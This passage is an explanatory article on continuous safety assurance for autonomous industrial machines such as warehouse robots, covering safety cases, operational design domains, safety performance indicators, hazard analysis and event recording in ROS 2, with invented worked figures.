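# Continuous assurance and operational observability for autonomous industrial systems in service

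## What continuous assurance means and why one-time approval is not enough

Continuous assurance means keeping the case for a machine's safety valid for as long as the machine is in service. It applies to autonomous industrial systems, which are machines that move or act around people without a person controlling each movement. Examples include driverless vehicles, factory and warehouse robots, mining trucks, inspection robots and ships. Before such a machine starts work, somebody approves it as safe enough on the basis of tests, analyses and assumptions. The machine may then run for years. Throughout that time, engineers watch it in operation and compare what they find with what the approval assumed. Where the two differ, they correct the machine, the way people use it, or the argument for its safety.

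### The terms, applied to one machine

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a warehouse operator runs 100 identical wheeled robots that carry racks of goods through aisles where people also walk. Each robot runs 20 hours a day, so the fleet accumulates 2,000 robot-hours a day and 730,000 a year. A laser scanner on each robot measures the distance to whatever is ahead. When a person comes too close, the robot brakes to a halt, which engineers call a protective stop.

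Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The same robot would need fresh evidence if it were used in a hospital corridor instead. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or assessor, at a point in time, that a system meets stated requirements. For vehicles, this is usually called type approval. A robot may keep a valid certificate even after confidence in its safety is no longer justified.

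A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The top claim for the warehouse fleet is that robots cause fewer than one injurious contact with a person per million robot-hours. It rests on narrower claims, for instance that the scanner detects a person far enough away and that the brakes stop the robot in the distance left. A test report or an analysis supports each of these claims. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each claim, step of reasoning and piece of evidence its own box.

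The claim holds only inside the operational design domain (ODD), which is the conditions of place, weather, speed, traffic or site layout in which the system is designed to operate. For these robots, the ODD is dry, level indoor floors, a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and aisles open only to trained staff.

Monitoring means checking chosen signals against limits set in advance. The warehouse operator counts protective stops that leave less than 0.3 m between robot and person. At the baseline rate of one per 10,000 robot-hours, the fleet produces about 73 a year, or one every five days. At the claimed limit, there would be 0.73 injuries a year, far too few to learn from in time, so the operator tracks close stops as a precursor to injuries. A measure like this, with a threshold and a link to a claim in the safety case, is called a safety performance indicator.

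Monitoring covers only the signals that someone chose to track. Observability is the degree to which people can work out a system's internal state, and the causes of its behaviour, from what it records. The term comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kalman defined it precisely around 1960. Under his definition, a system is observable if its internal state can be determined from its outputs over a finite time. A linear system with *n* state variables, whose state *x* changes as d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* and whose output is *y* = *Cx*, is observable if and only if the matrix formed by stacking *C*, *CA*, and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*.

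A robot rolling down a straight aisle at constant speed has two state variables, position and speed. If it logs only its position, *C* is (1, 0) and *CA* is (0, 1). The rank is 2, and an engineer can recover both variables, since speed is the rate at which position changes. If it logs only its speed, *C* is (0, 1) and *CA* is (0, 0). The rank is 1, and an engineer cannot work out where in the aisle the robot was, however long the log is.

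Engineers who run machines in service use "observability" more loosely, as a matter of degree. A log entry such as "protective stop, 14:02, 0.25 m" is enough to count stops. To find out why the robot stopped so late, an engineer also needs the scanner readings, the braking command, the wheel speeds and the software version.

### Certification and continuous assurance compared

| | One-time certification | Continuous assurance |
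|---|---|---|
| Object of the judgement | A design, or one version of a system, against stated requirements | The system as it runs now, against the claims in its safety case |
| Timing | Before entry into service, and again at a renewal or major change | Throughout service |
| Evidence | Tests, simulations, analyses and audits from before release | The same, plus operating data, incidents, maintenance records and changes |
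| Who judges | An authority or independent assessor | The manufacturer and operator, with the authority reviewing their work |
| What ends the approval | Expiry, withdrawal, or a change outside its scope | Loss of support for a claim; the operator restricts or stops the machine until evidence supports the claim again |

Regulators increasingly ask for both a first approval and monitoring in service. In March 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules discussed draft regulations on automated driving systems. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules. The forum adopted one of the drafts in June as UN Regulation No. 185. A first approval still matters under such a scheme because it sets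 the level of risk against which the machine is later measured.

### Why a sound approval lapses

Habli's University of York slides, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, list what a safety argument typically depends on: a particular design, configuration and environment; a list of hazards and the claim that the list is sufficient; estimates of each risk; the effectiveness of the chosen safeguards; and the judgement that further safeguards were not reasonably practicable. Any of these can change, and Habli adds that they often do.

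The environment is the most obvious thing that can change after approval. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, shows an experimental system that uses a wing-mounted camera and a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft along the painted centreline of a runway. Its developers trained it in clear and overcast weather. In one run it reaches a runway intersection with no centreline. In another, among shadows and obscured markings, the network veers off the line, although nobody had altered the aircraft. In the warehouse, the equivalent might be a new dock door that lets low winter sun shine into the scanners.

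A software update can weaken a safety claim that it wasn't intended to affect. Suppose a new release recognises pallets better but adds a tenth of a second before braking begins. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels another 0.15 m in that time, which is half of the 0.3 m that separates an ordinary stop from a close one. The old stopping tests are still accurate for the old software, but they don't account for this extra distance.

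Wear has the same effect, but gradually. A vehicle moving at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. With fresh tyres and brakes, the robot slows at 1.5 m/s² and stops in 0.75 m. If wear reduces this rate to 1.1 m/s², the robot needs 1.02 m and loses 27 cm of margin, even though neither the code nor the building has changed.

Over time, people start to use the machine differently. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this practical drift and distinguish it from drift in the operating environment, outside the system's boundary. People relax a safeguard slightly to get more work done and, when nothing bad happens, relax another. The absence of accidents hides the shrinking safety margin. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping pace with traffic that is over the speed limit, which is not always unsafe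 but generally raises the risk.

Denney and Pai again use the taxiing aircraft as their example. One safeguard disengages the camera-based steering when its position estimate goes wrong. It fails in 8 of 32 flight tests, which gives an estimated reliability of 24/32, or 0.75. After deployment, operators let the steering stay engaged for longer to free the runway sooner, and by the original requirement the safeguard now fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. Denney and Pai describe the reliability with a beta distribution whose two parameters are the counts of successes and failures. Adding the new observations to the old ones gives 30 successes in 42 trials, which lowers the estimate to 0.714. The four failures also imply that the runway markings were obscured four times, which raises the estimated frequency of that cause from 0.05 to 0.067.

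With both figures in the risk model, the probability of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, a ratio of 1.49, but the risk stays in the same category of the matrix behind the approval. If the operators also tolerate larger deviations from the centreline and let the emergency braking act later, the probability rises to about 24 per 100,000, which is fifteen times the baseline and above the approved target. This may happen without any aircraft having left the runway.

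The numbers are illustrative, and the first step is less certain than the ratio of 1.49 suggests. The initial estimate of 0.75 has a standard deviation of about 0.075, twice the drop to 0.714, and the prototype carries only the averages forward. The more useful part is the rule that an operator who relaxes a safeguard must keep counting failures against the original requirement. If the definition of a failure changes with the practice, the count stays flat and the data don't show the drift.

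Finally, some hazards exist from the first day but nobody has encountered them yet. For example, once in 200,000 robot-hours, a worker might crouch behind a low trolley in a posture that the scanner software handles badly. A trial of 5,000 robot-hours before release would have about a 2.5% chance of including such an event, while the full fleet would encounter one every 100 days on average. Only the amount of exposure has changed, so it is debatable whether the approval lapsed or was too generous from the start.

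### Three time scales

These problems develop at very different speeds, and so do the responses to them. The fastest response happens on the machine within milliseconds. A runtime monitor checks conditions or behaviour during operation and can trigger a response. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher et al., 2025) describes a monitor for a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. The robot slows down when the dose rate passes a lower threshold, and halts and waits for retrieval when it passes an upper one. In both modes the controller ignores operator commands, so that nobody can steer the robot into danger. The halted state is a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped or restricted state that a system enters when it cannot safely continue.

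Across a fleet, the work takes days to months. Analysts pool records from many machines, look for rising rates, and decide whether a claim still has support. Denney and Pai separate the two levels in the same way, assessing risk at runtime during a single mission and revising the risk estimates between missions. In their 2023 slides, Denney and colleagues describe these levels as an inner and an outer loop. The approval process is slower, taking months to years, as the manufacturer submits changes and the authority reviews the record.

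One event can pass through all three. A warehouse robot detects a person and brakes within a fraction of a second, with 0.25 m to spare. That evening, the stop is added to the fleet's count. If the fleet records 15 such stops in a month, compared with the 6 expected at the baseline rate over 60,000 robot-hours, engineers re-examine the claim about stopping distance. If the cause is a design fault, the manufacturer and the assessor may spend the rest of the year deciding whether the certificate can remain in force.

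Short-term results need further analysis before they can support conclusions about long-term risk. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine-learning components, notes that runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint. After a month without violations, someone still has to calculate what that record implies about the chance of an injury.

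### How the idea developed

The modern safety case grew out of major accidents. Diemert's doctoral dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (University of Victoria, 2026), traces its notation to several of them, including the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 workers. Tim Kelly, who introduced Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), meant it to support an argument throughout a system's life. But Diemert writes that companies mostly treated the safety case as a "one-off" document, completed at the end of a project just before deployment.

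In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) report from their own experience that a "wrapping up" view is still widespread in the car industry. Engineers collect the evidence first and then build an argument around whatever they have, which biases the argument from the outset. They prefer Kelly's older proposal, in which the argument is developed alongside the design, and they require a process that keeps updating it after deployment. Habli cites the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which found that a gap between the documentation and the machine can create a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of actual safety.

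*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015), a four-page paper with an aviation example, proposes linking a safety case to operating data so that engineers re-evaluate its claims during service. In later slides, Habli describes a cycle for these dynamic safety cases in which engineers identify the doubtful points in the argument, monitor a measurable quantity for each, analyse how the data affect confidence in the claims, and respond. Some responses can be automatic. If an argument assumes that traffic density stays below a limit and the traffic exceeds it, a rule removes the branch of the argument that depends on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, another rule creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence.

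Nine years later Denney and Pai judged that such schemes indicate which part of an argument may have failed, but not how much the risk has changed. They therefore define dynamic assurance as "continued, justified confidence" that a system operates at a level of safety risk "consistent with an approved risk baseline". Other researchers use the same term for systems that trade safety against performance from moment to moment, and Denney and Pai warn that such trades may be how practical drift begins.

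Abeywickrama and colleagues then divided the work by stages of a system's life. Design-time assurance produces the evidence before deployment. Runtime assurance checks whether the system still meets its safety requirements under changing conditions, and evolution-time assurance restores confidence after an update or reconfiguration. They use "continuous assurance" for all three. To connect the stages, they attach notes to the boxes of the GSN diagram. A note can mark a claim as waiting for operating evidence, name the monitor that checks it, or estimate the effort needed to renew its evidence. When a monitor reports a violation, the claim reopens. After a system change, the notes show engineers which evidence to renew first.

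So far they have built only the design-time stage. A software plug-in reruns a mathematical check of the robot's model whenever an engineer edits the required properties, and it regenerates the matching part of the argument. Engineers still insert the notes by hand, and the runtime and evolution stages remain future work. This is fairly typical of the field, where complete working examples are harder to find than agreement on the aim. DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a position paper from a large certification company, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, both describe assurance as something that must continue throughout a system's life.

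### The objection that the argument was never valid

Traditional safety engineers have a reason to distrust these updates. In their 2023 slides, Denney and colleagues summarise the traditional view that a safety argument should not need frequent updates, and that if operation forces an update, the argument was invalid to begin with. An authority that approved the warehouse fleet based on its safety case would be right to feel misled if the operator submitted a new one every month.

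A safety argument is conditional. It concludes that the robots are safe *if* the floor stays dry, the brakes hold and only trained staff walk the aisles. When the brakes wear out, one of these premises becomes false, even though the reasoning is as good as it was at approval. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends making such changes visible by connecting each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence remains valid. Loba and colleagues stress that no one can list every relevant condition beforehand for machines in open surroundings. A University of York case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, goes further. It questions the idea that engineers can settle the risks of any system before deployment, and calls that idea plainly wrong for systems that adapt in operation.

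The reply does not cover every case, though. A worker could always have crouched behind the trolley, so an argument that the list of hazards was sufficient without that one was already defective when the assessor signed it. The slides by Denney and colleagues give a rough test for telling the situations apart. Engineers compare the measured frequency of each cause and the measured reliability of each safeguard with the values assumed in the safety case. If all of these are as good as predicted or better, but the estimated risk of an accident has still risen, the model is missing something. The slides then call the design incomplete if the risk is still below the approved target, or unsafe if it is above the target, in which case operation must stop. If instead a cause has become more frequent while the safeguards perform as before, the operator may strengthen a safeguard or accept the risk,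 provided it stays below the target. The test alone cannot show whether a cause really became more frequent or the engineers underestimated it from the start, so they also need the trend over time.

The objection is strongest against an operator who revises the claim to fit the data. If close stops in the warehouse double and the operator declares the doubled rate acceptable, the document is consistent again, but the people in the aisles are no safer. It therefore matters that Denney and Pai tie their definition to an approved baseline. The operator may revise the argument as often as the evidence requires, but cannot raise the permitted risk without going back to whoever approved it.

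## Deriving what to monitor from the safety case

An approved level of risk is only useful if someone can tell when a machine has moved away from it. Each warehouse robot produces hundreds of signals, from motor temperatures to scanner returns, and most of them have little bearing on whether a person gets hurt. The safety case helps an engineer choose among them, because it already sets out what has to be true for the robots to be safe. For the claim that the brakes stop a robot in the distance left, the work goes like this:

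1. Take the claim and find the evidence under it, in this case stopping tests with fresh tyres on a dry floor.
2. List the assumptions. The robot slows at about 1.5 m/s², the floor stays dry, and people do not step out directly in front of a moving robot.
3. Ask what could prove each assumption false in service. Worn tyres would disprove the first.
4. Choose a sign that somebody can measure. The wheel speeds during each stop give the braking rate.
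5. Set a threshold. At 1.3 m/s² the robot needs 0.87 m to stop rather than 0.75 m, and the operator decides that wear may consume no more than those 12 cm.
6. Name the response, its deadline and the person who owns it. The maintenance lead withdraws the robot before its next shift.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, requires almost the same list and adds how often the signal must update. The deadline is easy to leave out, but an alarm has no value if it arrives too late for anyone to intervene safely.

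### Attacking the argument in advance

The third step takes the most imagination. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) observe that engineers often monitor whatever information is available, or rely on judgement alone. They propose going through the safety case and arguing against it before the machine enters service. A dialectic argument records the objections to a claim next to the reasons for it. In their version, the operational dialectic argument, every objection is something that could become true during operation.

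Their example is a self-driving car with a component that detects objects. The safety case claims that this component meets a safety requirement, SR1. Test results show that it does, provided the test cases were sufficient and the test vehicle resembled the real one. The way engineers designed and developed the component gives further confidence.

For each element, the analyst identifies a foreseeable event that could defeat it and adds this to the diagram as a "challenge claim". None of these claims is true on the day of approval. The challenge to the claim about SR1 is that performance observed on the road falls short of the requirement, and the challenge to the claim about the test vehicle is that someone has changed the cars since deployment.

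Next, the analyst writes down what evidence would show each challenge to be true and how to detect it. The entries are what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger. For performance on the road, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy monitor missed pedestrian detections across the fleet, judge them per 1,000 miles, and set the trigger at 10% above the rate in the test results. For changes to the software, the trigger is any car running an unapproved version. A camera triggers a review six months after its last calibration. Several of these monitors are paperwork, such as change reports and maintenance records, and need no new sensor.

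The 10% figure depends on the margin by which the component beat SR1 in the tests. That margin was comfortable, so a rate 10% worse than in the tests still satisfies SR1, but it suggests that the tests no longer predict performance on the road.

After a trigger, someone has to assess how it affects every branch of the argument that depends on the evidence. The cars may be operating in surroundings that the tests did not cover, or the trigger itself may be wrong. The assessor then either records a rebuttal or restricts the cars, such as by lowering their speed, keeping them out of an area or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want a named organisation to collect the data, which is difficult when manufacturers, fleet owners, independent garages and private owners each hold part of it.

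Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest that if missed detections pass the trigger but no significant incident has followed, it may be possible to argue that the risk remains tolerable. This rebuttal is weak, because practical drift also produces a record without significant incidents. Their other suggestion, that a second means of detecting pedestrians compensates for the shortfall, is better, provided that someone also measures how well the second means works. So far they have shown the method only on this simplified example, and they leave its evaluation on machines in operation to future work.

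### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, requires the developer to attach safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane, 2021) says that an SPI needs a threshold, a link to a claim, and values that come from measurement rather than calculation. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of the standard. UL added a more precise definition of this kind to the third edition in March 2023.

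Most numbers a company tracks fail this test. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers care about it, so it is a good key performance indicator (KPI), but it may have nothing to do with crashes. Even a camera's rate of missed objects is not an SPI by itself. Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough depends on what the other sensors catch, and only the safety case provides that context.

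An SPI also differs from a runtime monitor, which acts on one machine. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, a single incident does not show that the claim is false. Analysts have to check the fleet's history to see whether such incidents have occurred more often than the claim allows.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a breached threshold means the claim is false, but a claim can be false while its indicator stays within bounds. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's 10% trigger is consistent with this, even though it leaves SR1 satisfied, as long as the engineer says which claim the threshold belongs to. Ten per cent more misses disproves the claim that the tests predict performance on the road, but the component still meets SR1.

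UL 4600 separates lagging indicators, which count harm or failures that have already occurred, from leading indicators, which measure precursors. According to Ratiu and colleagues, lagging indicators alone do not satisfy the standard. It also highly recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with later lagging data, so that engineers can correct the predictions. TRL, a British transport research company, examined how a regulator might monitor automated vehicles in use and similarly concluded that a single measure based on traffic accident statistics is not sufficient.

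Good leading indicators often track faults that a backup hides. Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, describes a car with two redundant computers, one of which crashes every ten minutes. The other takes over each time, so a passenger could ride all day without noticing. If the safety calculation assumed one crash a year, both computers will fail together far sooner than predicted. The fallback's success rate also matters. If engineers assumed that a fallback works 99% of the time and it works 90% of the time, it fails ten times as often as they assumed.

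### Starting from hazards

Engineers can also derive indicators from a hazard analysis. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, diagram who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each control action could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. They then look for the circumstances that would lead to each of these problems.

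*A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (Leveson, 2014) contrasts indicators found this way with general ones that whole industries share, such as the size of a maintenance backlog. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018), which follow Leveson's approach, trace accidents to assumptions that were wrong from the start or became wrong later. Analysts identify the vulnerabilities, then the existing controls and their assumptions, and use these to develop indicators and plan responses.

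In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) extend the analysis to the individual machine. They use the causes that STPA identifies to decide what to monitor, where in the system to place the monitor, and in which context it applies. They evaluated the result by injecting hazards into a model of an automatic emergency braking system.

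Both routes lead to assumptions, but they tend to miss different ones. Suppose a warehouse worker asks the dispatch software to close an aisle while she clears up a spill. The request expires after ten minutes, and the software sends robots back in while she is still there. Every component has worked as specified, and no claim about scanners or brakes is false. An analyst who draws the control diagram will probably notice that the software receives no signal when a worker leaves, but one who only goes through the safety case will miss this unless it already includes a claim about closed aisles.

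On the other hand, a hazard analysis gives less reason to ask whether the test robots still resemble the fleet. That question is about the evidence, and it comes up naturally when someone challenges the safety argument. The sensible order is to run the hazard analysis, turn its findings into claims, and then derive the indicators from the completed safety case.

### Who needs which indicator

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's first trigger is hard to apply in practice because a car has no record of a pedestrian it failed to detect, so it cannot count its own misses. Koopman suggests a partial remedy for vehicles that combine three types of sensor by voting. Whenever two of them report an object and the third does not, the car logs a probable miss by the third. The car logs nothing if all three miss the same pedestrian.

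Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty while building four prototype vehicles in a German project with about 40 partner institutions. Their paper, *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describes a process that divides the work among four roles. Safety engineers start from the hazards and say what they would like to know, such as the probability of missing a pedestrian at a crossing. Function experts, who build the individual components, say what the vehicle can measure instead. They might run several versions of the detection network and record how much the outputs differ, or track weather, time of day and speed, which affect how well detection works.

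The function experts also work upwards from the faults they know, such as sunlight blinding a camera, a plastic bag covering its lens, or a processor overheating. A failed processor cannot report this itself, so a separate piece of hardware must monitor its regular "heartbeat" signal. System architects then check whether the vehicle can carry each signal. Coordinators keep a shared log with a description, a unit and a range of possible values for every indicator, and merge duplicates.

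Schubert and colleagues report that before the project adopted this process, it was often unclear who had to specify what. Safety engineers saw the need for indicators, while function experts often saw supplying them as an extra burden. Explaining why each indicator was needed helped. At the end, the project still could not fully trace each signal back to its reason, and the process does not cover thresholds. It also serves vehicles that assess their own condition while driving, and leaves fleet-wide monitoring for later. Even so, it shows why choosing what to monitor has to start early, because nobody can monitor a signal in service if the architecture has no channel for it.

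### Five indicators for the warehouse fleet

Thresholds should follow from the approved risk. Denney and Pai define an indicator as a metric, a threshold and an exposure. If the target allows one runway excursion per million taxi operations, the threshold is one and the exposure is a million operations. The same method converts the warehouse fleet's top claim into an indicator, but the fleet needs 500 days to accumulate a million robot-hours.

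Close stops give an earlier answer but require another assumption. Suppose the safety case assumes one injurious contact for every 200 close stops. The limit of one injury per million robot-hours then allows 200 close stops in that time, or 12 in a month of 60,000 robot-hours. The baseline is 6 a month. The operator sets the trigger at 10 to leave some room below the limit, and accepts that chance alone will set it off about once a year. Denney and colleagues set the threshold at the expected count, which would be 6 here. The fleet would exceed that in about four months out of ten with nothing wrong. That rate is acceptable for their purpose of prompting a recalculation of the risk, but far too high for a trigger that slows down robots.

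The assumption about people needs its own indicator. A painted line separates a walkway from the robot lane in each aisle, and the safety case assumes that people step over it no more than 30 times per 1,000 robot-hours. If every crossing carries the same risk, 50 crossings per 1,000 robot-hours would bring close stops to their trigger, so the operator acts at 40. Crossings are 300 times as common as close stops, so a change in people's habits shows up within a week.

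| Indicator | Type | What it tests | Trigger | Response and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injurious contacts | Lagging | Top claim: fewer than one per million robot-hours | One starts an investigation; a second within a million robot-hours stops the fleet | Operator's safety manager, same day |
| Close stops (under 0.3 m) | Leading | Robots detect people and brake in time | 10 in 60,000 robot-hours | Safety engineer caps speed at 1 m/s in the affected aisles within a day, then looks for the cause |
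| Braking rate | Leading | Tyres and brakes perform as they did in the tests | Below 1.3 m/s² on any robot | Maintenance lead withdraws the robot before its next shift |
| People crossing into the robot lane | Leading | Staff keep to the walkway | 40 per 1,000 robot-hours over a week | Site manager finds out why within a week; robots slow down in that aisle meanwhile |
| Robots left standing on an escape route 30 seconds after a fire alarm | Leading in drills, lagging in a fire | Robots do not hinder evacuation or fire crews | One robot | Fire safety officer closes that route to robots at once; manufacturer corrects the parking rule |

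Before reminding staff of the rules in response to the fourth indicator, the site manager should check whether something is blocking the walkway or picking targets have become too tight, since a reminder would fix neither problem.

### How the choice goes wrong

An easy mistake is to monitor what the machine already logs, such as battery charge and racks moved per hour, even though neither tests a claim about safety. JRC's *Safety Performance Indicators*, guidance from the European Commission's research centre, warns that such numbers take effort and draw attention away from what matters, until management bases its decisions on the metrics. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the indicators work. One of them flags any loss that occurs while every lower-level indicator is within bounds. For example, if a warehouse robot injures someone and none of the four other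 indicators had reached its trigger, the set is missing an indicator or has a trigger in the wrong place.

A team can also set thresholds and then fail to act on them. A second meta-SPI flags when a threshold is breached again before anyone has finished analysing the last breach, a sign that the safety team has more alarms than it can handle. A third flags breaches that continue after the response. If close stops stay above 10 a month with the speed cap in place, the cap is not working, and Ratiu and colleagues would tighten the restrictions, grounding the fleet if necessary. Their list is a starting point, and they have not yet validated it in practice.

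It is harder to notice when an indicator improves but the risk does not. The close-stop count has this weakness because a robot makes a protective stop only after its scanner detects someone. Suppose dust on the scanners hides one person in five. The robots pass those people without braking, close stops fall from 6 a month to about 5, and the monthly report shows an improvement. None of the other leading indicators would reveal the problem, and the count of people in the robot lane would also fall because it uses the same scanners. The operator needs an independent source, such as ceiling cameras in a few aisles, to compare with what the robots detected.

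Crash counts miss some harms. A driverless car that blocks the exit of a fire station may delay a rescue without hitting anyone. Koopman therefore counts negative effects on society as losses, alongside injury and damage. Totals can also hide harm. Koopman (2023) imagines self-driving cars that halve road deaths while every remaining victim is a pedestrian, or while workers at emergency scenes face ten times their present risk. Either outcome would count as an improvement under a safety case whose only top claim is about total deaths.

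Deriving indicators from the safety case does not solve this, because an indicator can only test a claim that somebody has written. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to the creator of the safety case. The warehouse operator has a fifth indicator only because someone thought to ask the fire crew how robots might affect them.

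## Recording enough to explain what the system did

The warehouse operator can see from a rise in close stops that something has changed. To find out what changed, the operator needs a fuller record of individual events, because there is no driver to ask. AVSC (2020), an industry consortium for driverless vehicles, notes that when software replaces the driver, its sensing, processing and control raise new questions about what to record.

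### What an engineer needs to find out

Take the protective stop at 14:02 that left 0.25 m between robot and person. To explain it, an engineer needs to know:

- what the robot sensed, and whether each sensor was working;
- what it inferred, such as where the person was and where the robot itself was;
- what it chose to do, which options it rejected, and the rule or score that decided between them;
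- which versions of the software, settings and map it was running;
- what remote staff saw, and what they told the robot to do.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, asks for some of this in official incident reports on driverless cars. It wants each report to state whether the car had left its ODD, whether a relevant system had failed, whether the car had asked a human to take over or begun moving to a minimal risk condition, and whether remote staff had helped or driven. An engineer also needs details of any remote help, such as how old the picture was when someone acted on it. If someone told the robot to proceed based on a picture that was two seconds old, the robot may have moved 3 m since the camera took it.

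A good way to choose which signals to record is to list the possible explanations for a fault and check that the recorded signals could distinguish them. Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues do this for a fleet of NASA rovers in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*. Suppose a rover receives a command to move forward and its speed stays at zero. The motors may have failed, or the wheels may be spinning in dust. A log of commands and speeds looks the same in both cases, but adding motor current can distinguish them.

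### Metrics, logs, traces and sensor recordings

Engineers use four kinds of record. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as processor load. A log is a list of time-stamped entries about separate events, such as protective stops. A sensor recording preserves the scans and images themselves. A trace follows one event through the software and shows when each step began and ended.

The trace for the stop at 14:02 might show the scanner measuring a person 1.30 m ahead and the detection program publishing the person's position 30 ms later. The planner, which decides how the robot moves, picks up this message after another 110 ms, and the brakes begin to act 60 ms after that. The robot covers 0.30 m in those 200 ms and another 0.75 m while braking, which leaves a gap of 0.25 m. Normally the planner picks up such a message within 10 ms, and the gap would have been 0.40 m. The other records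 might show that the processor was busy and that the person was in plain view, but only the trace shows that the extra 100 ms passed before the planner picked up the message.

This works only if the clocks agree. If the clock on the planner's computer were 110 ms behind the others, the trace would show the planner responding immediately and the brakes taking 170 ms, and the engineer would look for a fault in the brakes. *Analyze, Debug, Optimize* (2022), a paper on tracing robots' perception and mapping software, therefore requires engineers to synchronise traces from different computers before analysing them together. Times alone are also ambiguous when several people are in the aisle, so each message should carry the identifier of the scan it came from. An engineer can then match a braking command to the right person.

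### Recording and tracing in ROS 2

Many robots run on ROS 2, an open-source framework in which programs called nodes publish messages on named topics and subscribe to the topics they need. A tool called rosbag saves these messages to a file. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) lists the 15 topics recorded for a mobile robot with a gripper, including camera images, joint positions, console logs, diagnostics, the current step of the task, and the robot's estimated position with its uncertainty. A warehouse operator would have to add the software version, the map version and the commands from remote staff, none of which has its own topic on that list.

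Rosbag can save only the messages that nodes publish, so the planner's 110 ms delay would not appear directly in a recording. *ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) records this kind of timing with tracepoints, places in the ROS 2 code that write a short time-stamped entry whenever a node publishes or receives a message, or starts or finishes processing one. To keep the entries short, the tool stores details such as topic names once at start-up and uses only identifiers afterwards. With every tracepoint switched on, messages took an average of 0.0033 ms longer to arrive, which is negligible compared with a 110 ms delay.

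The entries still have to be joined into a path. The method in *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) does this automatically where one message leads directly to another. Where the link is indirect, a developer has to annotate the code to show which inputs feed the result. For example, in a simulated self-driving system, Bédard and colleagues traced a node that stores the latest message from each of six topics and combines them whenever a timer fires. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes further tools, including TILDE, which tracks messages and checks deadlines while the robot is running.

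Explaining why the planner was late takes more than a record that it was late. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) describes recording a racing car's ROS messages and using separate scripts to log processor load, memory, network traffic and running processes. Recording also uses processor time, so heavy recording can itself cause such delays.

### Learned components

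An engineer can read a hand-written braking rule and see why it applied. A neural network's output depends on millions of internal values. Saving them all would show what the network calculated, but an engineer could not tell just by reading them why it labelled a crouching worker as a pallet.

An engineer can explain an error more easily if the system saved the exact input, the model version, the output with its confidence score, and the alternatives that came close. Suppose the network labelled a person as a pallet, scoring "pallet" 0.62 and "person" 0.31. The correct label scored fairly high, so the engineer may look first at the lighting or the decision threshold. If "person" had scored 0.01, a gap in the training data would be a more likely explanation. For a learned planner, the equivalent record is the paths it compared and the score of each. These scores can't be treated as probabilities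 unless someone has checked them against outcomes, because a network can give a wrong answer a very high score.

With the input and the model version, engineers can also rerun the network and change one thing at a time. If the label switches to "person" once they edit the trolley out of the image, the trolley probably contributed to the error. They should also keep the original output to confirm that the rerun reproduces it. If the network combines several images over time, they need the earlier images to rerun it. Some robots can generate an explanation in words, but engineers have to check that text against the record like any other output.

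### Continuous, triggered and sampled recording

Assume that each warehouse robot produces 50 MB of data a second. That is realistic for a robot with several cameras: *Boxi* (2025), a paper on a research sensor unit for robots, reports about 25 GB in 10 minutes, or 42 MB a second. Saving everything from the fleet would take

50 MB/s × 3,600 s × 2,000 robot-hours = 360 TB a day.

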